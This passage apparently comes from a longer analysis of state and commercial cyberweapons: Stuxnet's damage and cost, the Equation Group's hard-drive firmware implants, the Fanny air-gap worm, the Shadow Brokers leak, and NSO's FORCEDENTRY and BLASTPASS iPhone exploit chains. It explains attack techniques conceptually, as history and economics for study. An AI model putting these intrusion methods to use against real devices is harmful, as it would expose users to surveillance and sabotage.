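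On 17 June 2010, the Belarusian security company VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet, and the attackers quickly lost many of their tools. The company that had issued the two certificates revoked them in July. Microsoft fixed the shortcut flaw in August and the print-service flaw in September. Antivirus companies had had access to the quieter early version since 2007, but nobody recognised it until researchers could compare it with the later versions.

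### Why a stealthy operation became a noisy one

The early version looked much like an ordinary Step 7 project and used no Windows exploits. The later one carried several zero-days, which were bound to interest any analyst who saw them. Langner thinks the attackers had become less worried about discovery because the operation, which began as an attempt to slow Iran's nuclear programme, had become a test of a new kind of weapon, with new people in charge. The Langner Group describes a "new center of gravity in Maryland", the US state where the NSA has its headquarters. The new leaders may even have seen a benefit in exposure, since it would show the world what the United States could do.

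All of this is inference from the code, and Langner says he does not know whether the attackers intended it. McDonald and colleagues found that the early version was partly built on a different software platform from the later ones, and that the two platforms probably had different developers, which is one piece of evidence for a change of staff.

The idea that the attackers no longer cared about discovery is less convincing, because they took steps to avoid it. In January 2010 they signed a driver with a stolen certificate to make it look legitimate. They also hid their files on Windows and their code on the controllers.

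A simpler explanation is that the attackers lost their access or were disappointed with the valve attack, as McDonald and colleagues suggest. If so, the chance of success without the exploits (p0 in the earlier rule) had fallen, so the exploits were worth using even though they made discovery more likely. The public evidence cannot settle which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

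### How much damage Stuxnet did

*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), a report by the Institute for Science and International Security, estimates that Iran removed about 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. That was more than the IR-1's usual breakdowns would explain. The estimate relies on counts by International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, which the Christian Science Monitor reports. Natanz had 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, and by February 2010 Iran had taken about 1,000 of them out of service.

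The timing fits the speed attack, which had begun to spread the previous summer. The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz* also quotes Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who said in November 2010 that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". But nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and Langner accepts that the 2009 problems could in theory have had another cause. In November 2010, inspectors reported an unexplained halt to enrichment at Natanz. Albright, Stricker and Walrond asked in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (2010) whether Stuxnet was responsible.

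Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme range from under three months to two years. Langner gives the longest estimate, two years, which his company first suggested as a forecast, partly because it thought Iran would do best to scrap every computer involved, including contractors' computers. Smythe, in *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, puts the setback at one to two years but adds that Iran made up for the lost centrifuges by running the others harder. Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell University researcher, puts it at less than three months.

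Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure Stuxnet's effect by the number of centrifuges or by the stockpile of low-enriched uranium. The Iran Times quotes a later report from the Institute for Science and International Security, which found that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but did not delay the growth of that stockpile.

The losses may also have limited Iran's later expansion, because the same report estimated that it had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s. Iran had already installed 9,000 and lost another 1,000 to ordinary breakdowns, so 1,000 more was a large share of what remained.

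Langner argues that a more violent attack would not have achieved much more, since in the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in reserve. A slow campaign of unexplained failures plausibly also made Iran's engineers doubt their own competence, but nobody has measured this effect. Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium kept growing, so the case that Stuxnet delayed the program by two years looks weak.

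### What it cost

The published cost estimates differ by a factor of a hundred:

- The Langner Group estimated early on that development had cost about $10 million.
- Smythe gives $300 million for six years of research, development and use.
- The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported a billion dollars. In a comment under Cluley's *Stuxnet*, a blog post about that figure, a reader relays an estimate by Costin Raiu, a former research director at Kaspersky. Raiu put the malware at $20 million and the whole operation at $1 billion.

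Raiu's split accounts for most of the difference. Symantec thought that five to ten core developers could have written Stuxnet in about six months, with many others testing and managing the work. The rest of the money would have gone to intelligence, getting the code into the plant, and test equipment. The malware alone cost about as much as an OC4 operation or slightly more by RAND's budget ceilings, and the whole operation could have reached the OC5 ceiling.

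Langner believes the attackers tested Stuxnet on a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges filled with uranium hexafluoride, because empty ones react quite differently to changes in pressure and speed. He also estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack.

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, used Stuxnet to test the common belief that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. She defined the balance by comparing the value of the attack minus its cost with the value of the defence minus its cost. She concluded that Stuxnet very likely cost the United States and Israel much more than it cost Iran. She also estimated that each side saw the benefits as about a hundred times greater than the costs, so the decision-makers probably paid little attention to the costs.

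Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), a policy brief on the same research, finds that most of the costs on both sides were for skilled labour, including hackers, system administrators and nuclear engineers. The attackers' main expense was intelligence. Knowledge such as how Iran controlled the pressure in its centrifuges was mostly in engineers' heads, so the attackers could not get it by hacking and needed human spies, who are expensive and take risks.

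Slayton's ratio of a hundred to one assumes that the benefit was the value each side placed on Iran's nuclear weapons programme. If the attackers spent $300 million, for example, the ratio implies that they valued their goal at about $30 billion. But Slayton estimates that they delayed the programme by less than three months. That delay alone would be worth far less, and the operation might not look worth the money in hindsight. The ratio is more useful for explaining why the attackers went ahead than for judging the result.

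Langner considers digital weapons "dirt cheap" compared with conventional weapons. This is compatible with Slayton's analysis, which compares the attackers' costs with the defenders'. An Israeli official had estimated that an air strike would delay Iran by two or three years, but a strike would have cost far more than developing Stuxnet and might have started a war. Stuxnet could therefore be expensive for a cyberattack and still be the cheapest serious option. The attackers also had a cheaper and more familiar option, since Langner reports that saboteurs had previously supplied Iran with faulty mechanical and electrical parts.

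*Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, Valeriano's (2017) review of Slayton's article, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier and a poor basis for general claims about cyber conflict. This is a fair criticism of Slayton's broader argument, but it does not affect her account of Stuxnet.

### Could others copy it without a state's resources?

Langner accepts that Stuxnet required a state, above all for the intelligence, infiltration and testing, but he argues that copycats could manage without one. He says Stuxnet used legitimate product features to attack the controllers and needed no zero-days at that level. A manufacturer can patch a bug quickly, but a feature may stay in use for years. Once someone works out how to feed a controller false readings, others can build the method into software that less skilled attackers can use.

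Copycats could also choose easier targets. Natanz was unique and secret, but many power stations and chemical plants use the same few brands of equipment in similar arrangements, so an engineer who knows one plant already knows much about the others. Hiding Stuxnet accounted for at least half of its cost, which attackers who did not care about secrecy could avoid. Langner expected copycats to hit many ordinary sites at once, with less precision.

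Slayton's findings are evidence against part of this. Even in a standard plant, someone has to know which change will cause damage and whether the safety systems will prevent it, and much of that knowledge is unwritten. Langner argues that control engineers are easy to recruit because they are poorly paid, but the attackers would still need to test their work or accept that it may fail. A criminal group might accept that risk more readily than a state with a single secret target.

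Van Dine warned in 2017 that anyone could find Stuxnet's code online. The sabotage code is of little direct use elsewhere because it checks for the particular layout of Natanz. Others can reuse the general method and, on unpatched computers, the Windows exploits.

In 2013 Langner thought attacks inspired by Stuxnet would almost certainly follow, and he could not explain why none had yet hit American infrastructure. Smythe cites a count of 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016, of which only 40 seriously damaged or sabotaged networks or systems. The count covers states rather than criminals or terrorists, so it does not refute Langner. But it suggests that Stuxnet's publicity did not make sabotage common, even among attackers with the resources for it.

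## Equation Group: espionage tools hidden in disk firmware

The Equation Group used a common stock of spying tools on thousands of computers for more than a decade, whereas Stuxnet's sabotage code targeted a single plant. Two of the group's exploits later appeared in Stuxnet. The Russian security company Kaspersky exposed the group in February 2015 and named it for its fondness for encryption. The group was almost certainly the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations (TAO). In 2016 and 2017, somebody published a large part of its tools online, and other attackers used one of the exploits in WannaCry and NotPetya, which each caused billions of dollars in damage.

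### The tools and how Kaspersky found them

The discovery began with a computer in the Middle East that analysts called the "Magnet of Threats" because at least five other hacking groups had infected it. According to Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015), analysts studying one of those infections found a module that belonged to none of these groups. They searched for similar code and shared control servers, and found six main families of tools. The group had registered some of its internet domains as early as 1996, and its main server probably dated from August 2001.

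The table combines Kaspersky's descriptions with dates from Antiy Labs' *A Trojan That Can Modify the Hard Disk Firmware* (2015). The names are Kaspersky's own.

| Tool | Approximate dates | Role |
|---|---|---|
| EquationLaser | 2001–2004 | Early implant for Windows 95 and 98 |
| EquationDrug | 2003–2013 | Full spying platform that accepted plug-ins |
| DoubleFantasy | 2004–2012 | Validator that also kept a way back into the computer |
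| Fanny | 2008–2011 | Worm that mapped air-gapped networks |
| GrayFish | 2008 onwards | Successor to EquationDrug for newer versions of Windows |
| TripleFantasy | 2012 onwards | Backdoor, apparently a newer validator |

Kaspersky could have found the group earlier. Its automatic systems blocked Fanny in December 2008, about five months after the group built it, but the company did not describe the group until six years later.

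### From first contact to full control

Many infections began on the web. The attackers planted a script in jihadist discussion forums. It skipped visitors who had not logged in and those using certain internet providers in Jordan, Turkey and Egypt. It sent everyone else's forum username to a server, which could then select targets. The group also used advertisements on popular Middle Eastern websites.

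Kaspersky identified seven exploits, at least four of which were zero-days when the group used them. It also saw an attack on the Tor Browser, which hides a user's location, but could not recover the exploit. The attackers had ten exploits available but tried no more than three on any computer, and left it alone if all three failed. They may have done this partly to limit how many exploits a failed attack could reveal.

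After a scientific conference in Houston, some participants received a CD-ROM by post at home with the conference papers and a slideshow. The disc also ran an installer that used two of the group's exploits, which Kaspersky says were both zero-days, to install DoubleFantasy. Kaspersky suspects interdiction, meaning that the attackers intercepted the discs in the post and replaced them. It does not believe the organisers were responsible. The method was risky because a disc could remain as evidence for years, even if the malware deleted itself from the computer.

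DoubleFantasy then checked whether the victim was important enough for the group's better tools. Antiy Labs found that the program reported the computer's network address, registered owner, organisation and installed software, among other details. It also looked for 13 security products, including 360, which is used mostly in China. Antiy took this as further evidence that China was a target. If the victim was of no interest, the attackers could order DoubleFantasy to delete itself.

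The attackers upgraded the other infected computers to a full platform. On older versions of Windows, this platform was EquationDrug, for which Kaspersky found 35 plug-ins. EquationDrug hid stolen data in fake font files and probably deleted itself if it received no commands for several months.

On newer versions of Windows, the group used GrayFish, which took control during startup, before Windows loaded. GrayFish kept its code encrypted in the Windows settings database, so antivirus software had no malicious program file to find. It unpacked itself in four or five stages and self-destructed if any stage failed. One of the decryption keys came from an identifier unique to the victim's Windows folder, so an analyst with a copy of GrayFish but not that identifier could not decrypt the rest of its code.

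Even GrayFish relied partly on old flaws. It loaded a genuine driver from CloneCD, a disc-copying program, and exploited a flaw in it to get into the core of Windows. Researchers had discovered the flaw in 2009, but six years later nobody had revoked the driver's digital signature, so Windows still accepted the driver.

### Rewriting the disk's own software

On a few computers, the group went further and replaced the hard drive's firmware. This firmware runs on a small computer inside the drive and retrieves the data that Windows requests, so Windows receives only the data that the firmware returns.

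The process had three main steps:

1. A module in EquationDrug or GrayFish selected a drive by its serial number and identified the model.
2. It sent the drive a series of commands, many of them undocumented and specific to the manufacturer, to replace the firmware with a version supplied by the attackers.
3. When the computer next started, the new firmware could supply a false boot record, the first code a computer runs from its disk. This code could put the implant back.

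The implant could therefore come back even after someone wiped the disk. The module also gave the attackers a hidden storage area on the drive. Costin Raiu, then Kaspersky's research director, said GrayFish could capture the password of an encrypted disk and save it there.

Raiu also explained why an infected drive is so hard to detect. Most drives have a command for writing new firmware but none for reading it back, so antivirus software cannot inspect it. A laboratory can sometimes copy the firmware through a diagnostic connection on the drive, as Zaddach, Kurmus and colleagues did in *Implementation and Implications of a Stealth Hard-Drive Backdoor* (2013). But few owners would try this unless they were already suspicious, and the drive might show no obvious sign of infection. The researchers' own backdoor slowed the disk by less than 1 percent, a smaller effect than changing the cable.

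Experts disagree about how much inside knowledge the attackers needed. Raiu said there was "zero chance" that someone could rewrite a drive's firmware using public information, so the group must have had the manufacturers' source code. Western Digital said it had not given its code to government agencies. Former intelligence operatives said the NSA could get source code in several ways, such as by requesting it for a security review before the government bought a product.

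Zaddach and colleagues had already shown that Raiu's claim was too strong. They put a backdoor into a commercial drive in about ten person-months, using only public information and reverse engineering. Their prototype could alter data as the drive wrote it, but it became unstable when reading several blocks in a row. They concluded that moderately funded criminals and academic researchers could do the same.

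The Equation Group's task was larger. The 2010 version of its module covered six categories of drive, and the 2013 version covered twelve, including some solid-state drives. At ten person-months each, twelve categories would take ten person-years. This estimate is rough, because shared code between similar drives would reduce the work, while making a tool dependable takes more work than building a prototype. But a large agency could easily staff a project of that size, even without source code.

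In *Drive Firmware Security*, the pseudonymous analyst trulycrisp found that some of the module's commands match an internal Western Digital manual from 2006. That is consistent with inside access, though the group could also have worked out the commands by studying the drives. Disk firmware skills were uncommon in 2015. Antiy Labs admitted that its analysis was going very slowly because it knew too little about the subject.

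Kaspersky found the module on only a few victims' computers and concluded that the group probably reserved it for the most valuable targets or for unusual circumstances. The true number could be higher, since the group's malware often deleted itself and nobody could scan the drives. Even so, the module's rarity among the infections Kaspersky did find suggests that the group used it selectively.

### Fanny and the air gap

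Fanny was a worm that carried information into and out of air-gapped networks on USB sticks. Kaspersky describes the method:

1. Fanny created a hidden storage area on a USB stick.
2. When someone plugged the stick into a computer with no internet connection, Fanny infected it, collected basic information about the system and saved this in the hidden area.
3. When the stick later reached an infected computer that was online, Fanny sent the information to the attackers' server.
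4. The attackers could put commands in the hidden area, and Fanny would run them the next time the stick was in the isolated computer.

The attackers could therefore map an isolated network and send it commands, but they had to wait for someone to carry the USB stick back and forth. Stuxnet had no such return channel at Natanz.

The Equation Group's Fanny worm used two exploits that later appeared in Stuxnet. One was the shortcut exploit for USB sticks, and the other gave the worm higher access rights. The group built Fanny in July 2008, and Stuxnet's makers adopted the two exploits in June 2009 and March 2010. Kaspersky concluded that the two teams were either the same or worked closely together. It also found signs of the group's malware on some of the first computers that Stuxnet infected.

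Raiu thought the group might have used Fanny to scout targets for Stuxnet in Iran. Fanny could have done this for the later versions of Stuxnet, which attacked the rotors' speed, but not for the original valve attack, because that version existed by November 2007.

Sharing exploits saved work, but the discovery of one team's malware could harm the other team's operations. After researchers found Stuxnet in 2010, Microsoft fixed the shortcut flaw, which blocked Fanny's main way of spreading to computers with the patch.

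### Who the victims were

Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims in over 30 countries. The Japan Times' *Russian researchers expose breakthrough U.S. spying program* (2015) lists Iran as the country with the most infections, followed by Russia, Pakistan, Afghanistan, China, Mali, Syria, Yemen and Algeria. The United States, Britain, France and Germany also had victims. The targets included governments, armed forces, telecommunications and energy companies, banks, nuclear researchers, journalists, Islamic activists and companies that developed encryption. Many of the infected machines were servers, which can give access to a whole organisation.

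Because the malware could destroy itself, Kaspersky thought the total number of victims since 2001 was probably in the tens of thousands. It found what looked like serial numbers for infections in some of the code. These rose by 4,488 between 30 July and 16 October 2008, an average of about 1,750 a month, though Kaspersky put it at roughly 2,000. Nobody outside the group knows whether the numbers counted infections. If they did, most victims were probably infected only with the validator.

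These figures differ greatly from those for Stuxnet. The Equation Group used its basic tools widely but its best ones rarely, and it used the validator to help decide which tools each victim should get.

### Evidence that the group was the NSA

The Moscow Times (2015) reports that Kaspersky did not name a country and would say only that the group was closely linked to Stuxnet. A former NSA employee told reporters that Kaspersky's analysis was correct and that staff at the agency valued these tools as highly as Stuxnet. A second former operative said the NSA had a way to hide spyware in hard drives, but he could not say which operations had used it.

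The strongest technical evidence is an entry in a leaked NSA catalogue of spying tools, which the German magazine Der Spiegel published in December 2013. Schneier (2014) reprinted the entry in *IRATEMONK*. IRATEMONK was an implant in hard drive firmware that survived by substituting the boot record. It worked on drives from Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor and Samsung, the same four makers that Kaspersky found in the 2010 version of the module. The Finnish security company F-Secure noted the match the day after Kaspersky's report.

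The programmers had also left code names in the malware. One was GROK, which appears in other documents published by Der Spiegel as the name of a keylogger, a program that records what a user types. The GROK that Kaspersky found was also a keylogger, with many added functions. Some of the other code names had time stamps four hours behind UTC, which fits summer time on the US East Coast but also other places.

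GROK has a build date of August 2011 and the firmware module has one of June 2010, both before journalists published the documents. Unless someone forged those dates, any impostor who planted such clues could not have copied them from the press.

The catalogue lists IRATEMONK at a unit cost of $0 and as ready for immediate delivery. Since installing it on one more computer cost almost nothing, the group probably used it so rarely because of the consequences of discovery. Nicholas Weaver, commenting on Schneier's post, noted that anyone who found such an implant would know at once that it belonged to the NSA.

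### The Shadow Brokers

According to the Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, the NSA's TAO knew before Kaspersky published its report that the company was hunting for its malware, and rushed to replace implants in many countries with new ones it thought Kaspersky could not detect. When it published the report, Kaspersky also updated its antivirus software to remove the older implants. The NSA temporarily lost a considerable flow of intelligence, but officials were reportedly relieved that the report left out some tools they had feared Kaspersky had found.

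A much worse loss became public on 13 August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of the Equation Group's tools and posted a free sample. It released more over the following months, and on 14 April 2017 it published a large collection. The files included the list of drivers that later led researchers to fast16. They also included EternalBlue, a Windows exploit, and DoublePulsar, a backdoor that attackers could install after breaking in.

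By November 2017, investigators still did not know who had taken the files. Some of the tool kits were complete, which suggested that an insider might have carried them out on a USB stick. Other files seemed to come from different times and places. American officials suspected Russia. They had also arrested a contractor, Harold Martin, who had kept much of the same material at home, but they did not believe he had deliberately given it to the Shadow Brokers.

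EternalBlue was especially dangerous because it attacked the Windows system for sharing files over a network, so malware could use it to spread between computers without anyone opening a file. The NSA had used it for more than five years, according to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017), and had considered telling Microsoft about the flaw because it was so dangerous. It finally told Microsoft in early 2017. Microsoft released a patch in March, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, but many organisations had not installed it.

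In May 2017, the WannaCry malware used EternalBlue to spread to computers in at least 150 countries, where it encrypted files and demanded payment to restore them. NotPetya used the same exploit in June. Both caused billions of dollars in damage. According to the Star-Advertiser, attacks with the leaked tools forced hospitals in Britain, Indonesia and Pennsylvania to turn patients away, and an attack on a European subsidiary of FedEx cost the company $300 million. State hackers from North Korea, Russia and China all used EternalBlue.

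Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military, Fortune reported. He blamed the government for stockpiling flaws that it could not keep secret. The NSA says it tells software makers about more than 90 percent of the flaws it finds and keeps only the most valuable.

Earlier disclosure would have given people years to install a patch rather than two months. WannaCry would probably have had far fewer victims, although organisations that leave computers unpatched for years would still have been vulnerable. The NSA would have given up five years of intelligence, and outsiders do not know what that was worth.

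### How rivals copied tools before the leak

At least two other groups obtained some of the tools without the Shadow Brokers. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes one of them, also called Buckeye, which Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) connects to China. In March 2016, Buckeye used a version of DoublePulsar against a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, against a school or university in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers released DoublePulsar more than a year later.

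Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the tool from network traffic captured during an Equation Group attack. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, the program the Equation Group used to manage its exploits, which suggests that it had only part of the collection. It also had to supply its own zero-day to make the attack work. Other explanations, such as theft from a poorly protected server, are possible but less supported.

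The second case is older. Itkin and Cohen (2021) found in *The Story of Jian* that APT31 had taken an Equation Group exploit for a Windows flaw then unknown to the public. According to *Jian*, Check Point's summary of the research, the Chinese-affiliated group copied the exploit in 2014 and used it from at least 2015 until Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017. The American defence company Lockheed Martin had reported the attack to Microsoft, so APT31 may have used the copied exploit against an American target.

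Symantec's Eric Chien told CBS News that Buckeye's reuse of the tools was the first case of its kind his company had seen. But the Equation Group had already done something similar. Kaspersky found that the group had captured an exploit from the hackers behind Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and other American companies that investigators blamed on China. The group then used the exploit against government users in Afghanistan.

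These cases involve a risk that the rule in the first section leaves out. In that rule, L is the value of the later operations a state loses when somebody discovers its tool. But if the victim is another capable state, it may also keep the discovery quiet and use the tool itself. The original owner can then still believe the exploit is secret while a rival uses it against the owner's allies or companies. A state should therefore be more reluctant to use a good exploit against a country with skilled hackers than against one without them.

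### What the arsenal's loss cost

The Shadow Brokers leak did more damage than the exposure of any single operation could have. An agency that loses one tool loses the operations that depend on it, but the NSA lost many tools at once. These included some it had kept out of risky operations, a precaution that doesn't protect tools from theft from the agency itself.

Axelrod and Iliev's model can account for the risk of theft through persistence, the chance that an unused tool will still work next year. If the chance of theft is 5 percent each year, a tool kept for five years has about a 23 percent chance of being stolen. A higher risk weakens the case for saving an exploit for a better occasion. If an agency keeps all its tools in one collection, a single theft can also take the ones it would have used as replacements.

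The Shadow Brokers' leak harmed the NSA long after the files appeared. Former TAO employees told the Star-Advertiser that the agency had ended projects some people had worked on for a decade, because the leak included implants those projects relied on. The NSA was starting fewer new operations while it rebuilt its tools. It also questioned and suspended employees as it searched for the source, and experienced staff left for better-paid jobs. The NSA denied that morale had suffered.

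Schneier (2018), in *NSA Morale*, judged that the leaks had done the agency much more harm than Edward Snowden had, and that it would need most of a decade to recover. This was an outsider's estimate, and two facts suggest a faster recovery. None of the files dated from after 2013, so the NSA may have kept its newest tools, and TAO's engineers still knew how to build more. Staff departures would have hurt the agency more than the leaked tools in the long run, because it can replace a published exploit much faster than the people who can find new ones.

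## FORCEDENTRY: a commercial iPhone exploit sold to governments

FORCEDENTRY came from NSO Group, an Israeli company that sold governments the ability to break into iPhones, whereas states probably built fast16, Stuxnet and the Equation Group's tools for their own use. The zero-click exploit arrived through iMessage, Apple's messaging service, and installed NSO's Pegasus spyware, which could read messages, track the phone's location and switch on its microphone and camera.

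Beer and Groß of Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, ranked FORCEDENTRY among the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen. They thought NSO's capabilities rivalled those once believed to be limited to a handful of states. Any government that NSO accepted as a customer could now rent these capabilities.

### How an old backup exposed the exploit

In March 2021, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined the iPhone of a Saudi activist who chose to remain anonymous. It found traces of Pegasus and obtained a backup of the phone. When the lab later re-examined the backup, it noticed 31 files with names ending in .gif, which the phone had received just before the infection. *FORCEDENTRY* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2021) reports that none of them was a GIF. Twenty-seven were copies of one tiny Photoshop file, and each copy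 had crashed the process that prepares GIFs for iMessage. The other four were PDFs.

The files matched crashes the lab had seen on another hacked phone, so it sent the files to Apple on 7 September. Apple confirmed that they contained a zero-day and released a patch on 13 September. NSO's customers had been using the exploit since at least February, seven months before the patch.

Marczak and colleagues had two main reasons for attributing the exploit to NSO. The spyware erased some but not all of its traces from a database on the phone, a mistake Citizen Lab had seen only in NSO's Pegasus. One of its processes was also called "setframed", the same name used in a Pegasus attack on an Al Jazeera journalist in July 2020. Citizen Lab had not published that name, so an impostor could not have copied it from the lab's reports.

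### A PDF disguised as a GIF

iMessage plays GIFs, which are short animated images, in an endless loop. To set up the loop, the iPhone processed every incoming file whose name ended in .gif before it showed the message. Apple's programmers probably meant only to copy the file at this point, but the function they used decoded the image and drew it again. It also ignored the file's name when it worked out the format. An attacker could therefore send a file in any of more than 20 image formats, and the phone would open it.

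Apple had recently made iMessage harder to attack by introducing BlastDoor, a sandbox for incoming messages, in iOS 14. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits the damage if an attacker takes over the program inside it. Marczak and colleagues suspect that BlastDoor blocked NSO's previous iMessage exploit, KISMET, and that NSO developed FORCEDENTRY in response. The code for looping GIFs ran outside BlastDoor, in a less restrictive sandbox.

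The PDF contained an image in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s for compressing scanned pages. JBIG2 saves space by storing the shape of a letter once and drawing copies of it wherever the letter appears. Apple's decoder made a mistake when it counted these shapes. The mistake is now listed as CVE-2021-30860 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Beer and Groß explain how NSO exploited it:

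1. The decoder kept the count in a 32-bit number, which cannot exceed 4,294,967,295 and starts again from zero after that. A file with 4,294,967,300 shapes would give a count of 4. NSO's file pushed the count past the limit so that it ended on a small number of NSO's choosing.
2. The decoder reserved enough memory for that small number of shapes and began to store the address of every shape there. It soon ran out of room and wrote over whatever came next.
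3. NSO had arranged the phone's memory so that these extra addresses first overwrote the list the decoder was working through. The damaged entries no longer looked like collections of shapes, so the decoder stopped copying. Otherwise it would have written more than 32 gigabytes and crashed.
4. The last three addresses overwrote the record of the current page, including its height. The decoder now treated the page as enormous, so drawing commands could read and change memory far beyond it.

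### Adding numbers with pixels

NSO could now alter the phone's memory, but iPhones store data at unpredictable addresses, so it still had to calculate where to make the changes. An attacker exploiting a web browser would do this with JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The image decoder had no programming language, so NSO combined the decoder's drawing commands into a simulated computer that could do the calculations.

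JBIG2 can correct the shape of a letter by combining it with a second image, pixel by pixel, using the operations AND, OR and XOR. Each pixel is 0 or 1. AND gives 1 if both pixels are 1, OR if at least one is, and XOR if exactly one is. Computer chips do arithmetic with the same operations.

XOR and AND are enough to add two bits. XOR gives the last digit of the sum, and AND gives the digit to carry.

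| A | B | Carry (A AND B) | Last digit (A XOR B) | Sum in binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10, which is 2 |

With longer numbers, each column must also add the carry from the column to its right. If that carry is C, the column's digit is A XOR B XOR C, and its own carry is (A AND B) OR (C AND (A XOR B)). That takes five operations per column, or about 320 to add two 64-bit numbers.

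FORCEDENTRY used more than 70,000 JBIG2 commands to build a small computer with a 64-bit adder, a circuit for comparing numbers, and registers, which hold intermediate results. The exploit used this computer to search the phone's memory and calculate the addresses it needed. Beer and Groß show that the available operations can in principle carry out any computation, though more slowly than JavaScript.

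### How the exploit left the sandbox

The pixel computer's only job was to make the phone run a script hidden in the image. NSO wrote the script in a small language that Apple's software uses to filter data. Beer and Groß (2022) show that this language could do almost anything an ordinary program could. The script deleted a temporary copy of the file that had delivered the exploit, but evidently missed the copies that Citizen Lab found. It then sent a second script to CommCenter, a process that handles the phone's mobile service and runs outside the sandbox. Apple normally prevents a process from running a script it receives this way, so NSO put the second script inside an object that marked its contents as safe without checking them. In CommCenter, the second script sent the phone's model and software version to a server, then downloaded and ran the next stage.

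This escape relied on design mistakes rather than memory corruption, so Apple's defences against memory corruption could not stop it. Beer and Groß found it hard to tell where Apple's intended features ended and the flaws began, so the number of zero-days is a poor measure of how good this exploit was. The public catalogue entry covers the counting mistake, but much of NSO's skill went into the steps that followed.

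### Known targets and Apple's response

Citizen Lab had seen signs of the exploit in Bahrain before it had the files. Security Affairs' *New zero-click exploit used to target Bahraini activists’ iPhones with NSO spyware* quotes Citizen Lab's finding that Pegasus infected the iPhones of nine Bahraini activists between June 2020 and February 2021. The attackers used KISMET on some and FORCEDENTRY on others. Two of the nine lived in London, and at least one was there when the attackers broke into his phone.

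In December 2021, Reuters reported that NSO's spyware had also infected the iPhones of at least nine US State Department employees who worked in Uganda or on issues related to it. The spyware reportedly used the same flaw as FORCEDENTRY. Diplomats are a much more conventional target for advanced espionage than activists.

Apple corrected the counting mistake and, a week later, released iOS 15, which moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor. In iOS 15.1, it restricted the scripting language and changed the objects that NSO had used to get a script into CommCenter. After these changes, NSO would have had to replace several parts of FORCEDENTRY even if it had another flaw in an image decoder.

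In November 2021, the US government put NSO on its Entity List, which severely restricts American companies' dealings with the firm. Apple sued NSO the same month but dropped the case in September 2024 because continuing might have exposed important security information, according to *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026).

### BLASTPASS: another exploit two years later

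In September 2023, Citizen Lab caught NSO using a new zero-click exploit, BLASTPASS, against an employee of a civil society organisation based in Washington. The exploit worked on the latest version of iOS at the time. In March 2025, Project Zero published *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, in which Beer used samples he had obtained in collaboration with Amnesty International.

BLASTPASS also began with a mislabeled image sent over iMessage. The attackers put the image inside an Apple Wallet pass, a file that can hold a ticket or boarding pass. The image's name ended in .png, but it was really in WebP, another compressed image format. A flaw in the WebP decoder let the attackers write a single 32-bit value just beyond a block of memory. The decoder then detected that the file was invalid and stopped reading it.

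Beer first suspected, wrongly, that NSO had built another computer out of image operations. The compressed picture took up about one kilobyte of a 5.5-megabyte file, and nearly all the rest was in a field that camera makers use for their own notes. Reading this field made the phone reserve memory almost half a million times, probably to put something useful in the path of that single value. The field also contained a script in the same Apple language that FORCEDENTRY had used.

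Attackers could therefore still use the language despite Apple's 2021 restrictions. Beer (2023) had also found it in a separate iPhone exploit chain that started with a malicious link, which Google and Amnesty International discovered in April 2023.

Apple fixed BLASTPASS on 7 September 2023. Google's Chrome browser used the same WebP code, so Google released its own patch five days later. Crash records show that somebody still tried to use the WebP flaw against more devices in November, presumably hoping that their owners had not installed the update.

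We can't infer how long NSO needed to replace FORCEDENTRY from the two years between the discoveries, because it may have had other exploits in the meantime. Losing an exploit evidently did not put NSO out of business. Its chief executive, Yaron Shohat, testified in August 2024, almost a year after it lost BLASTPASS, that it had working ways to install Pegasus at that time.

### What governments paid

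The best public information about prices comes from a lawsuit over an older exploit. In 2019, NSO's software used a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature to attack about 1,400 phones in two weeks. WhatsApp and its owner, Meta, sued, and NSO's executives had to testify. Most of the prices they disclosed are from 2018 to 2020, before FORCEDENTRY.

The Jerusalem Post reported that, according to one executive, European governments paid a "standard price" of $7 million to hack 15 devices at a time. Hacking phones outside the customer's country cost another $1 million to $2 million. The CIA and the FBI together paid NSO $7.6 million. The CIA reportedly financed a purchase by Djibouti, while the FBI bought the software for testing.

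A damages expert gave a similar figure of up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence to the WhatsApp exploits, according to The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses*. NSO's revenue from these exploits in 2019 was at least $31 million.

At the standard price, each of the 15 places cost about $467,000. The cost per victim was lower, because a customer could presumably reuse a place once it was done with a phone. If the $31 million paid only for attacks on the 1,400 known phones, the average was about $22,000 per phone. Customers probably attacked more phones over the whole year, which would lower the average. $22,000 is not much more than RAND's budget ceiling for an operation by a single professional hacker (OC2) and far below its ceiling for one by a criminal group (OC3).

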